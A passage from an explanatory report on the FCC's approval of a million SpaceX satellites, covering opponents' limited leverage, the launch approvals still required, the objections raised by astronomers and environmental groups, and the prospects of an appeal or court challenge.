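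These opponents have much less power than a town's voters. A developer on the ground needs permission for each site, while one FCC bureau approved a million satellites in less than ten months and ruled the most common complaints out of scope. Most people who would see the satellites live in other countries and have no say in the decision. Boucher notes that the first satellites would fly just below Canadian ones.

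Some local opposition could return, though. Rockets would have to launch thousands of times a year from Texas, Florida and Louisiana, where neighbors would hear them and the FAA must review the environmental effects. SpaceX may find it harder to get approval for those launches than for the satellites.

The AAS said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the decision, and the environmental law group Earthjustice accused the FCC of failing to consider the environmental impact (Grossman, 2026, *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites*). News reports through December 2 mentioned no appeal, but opponents still had time. They have 30 days to ask the full commission to review a staff decision, and must do so before they can go to court.

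A court challenge would be difficult. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that Viasat's fear of debris from Starlink was too speculative to give it the right to sue. In 2024 the same court upheld the FCC's approval of more Starlink satellites without an environmental review. Both cases concerned thousands of satellites, so opponents could argue that a million would have effects the judges had no reason to consider.
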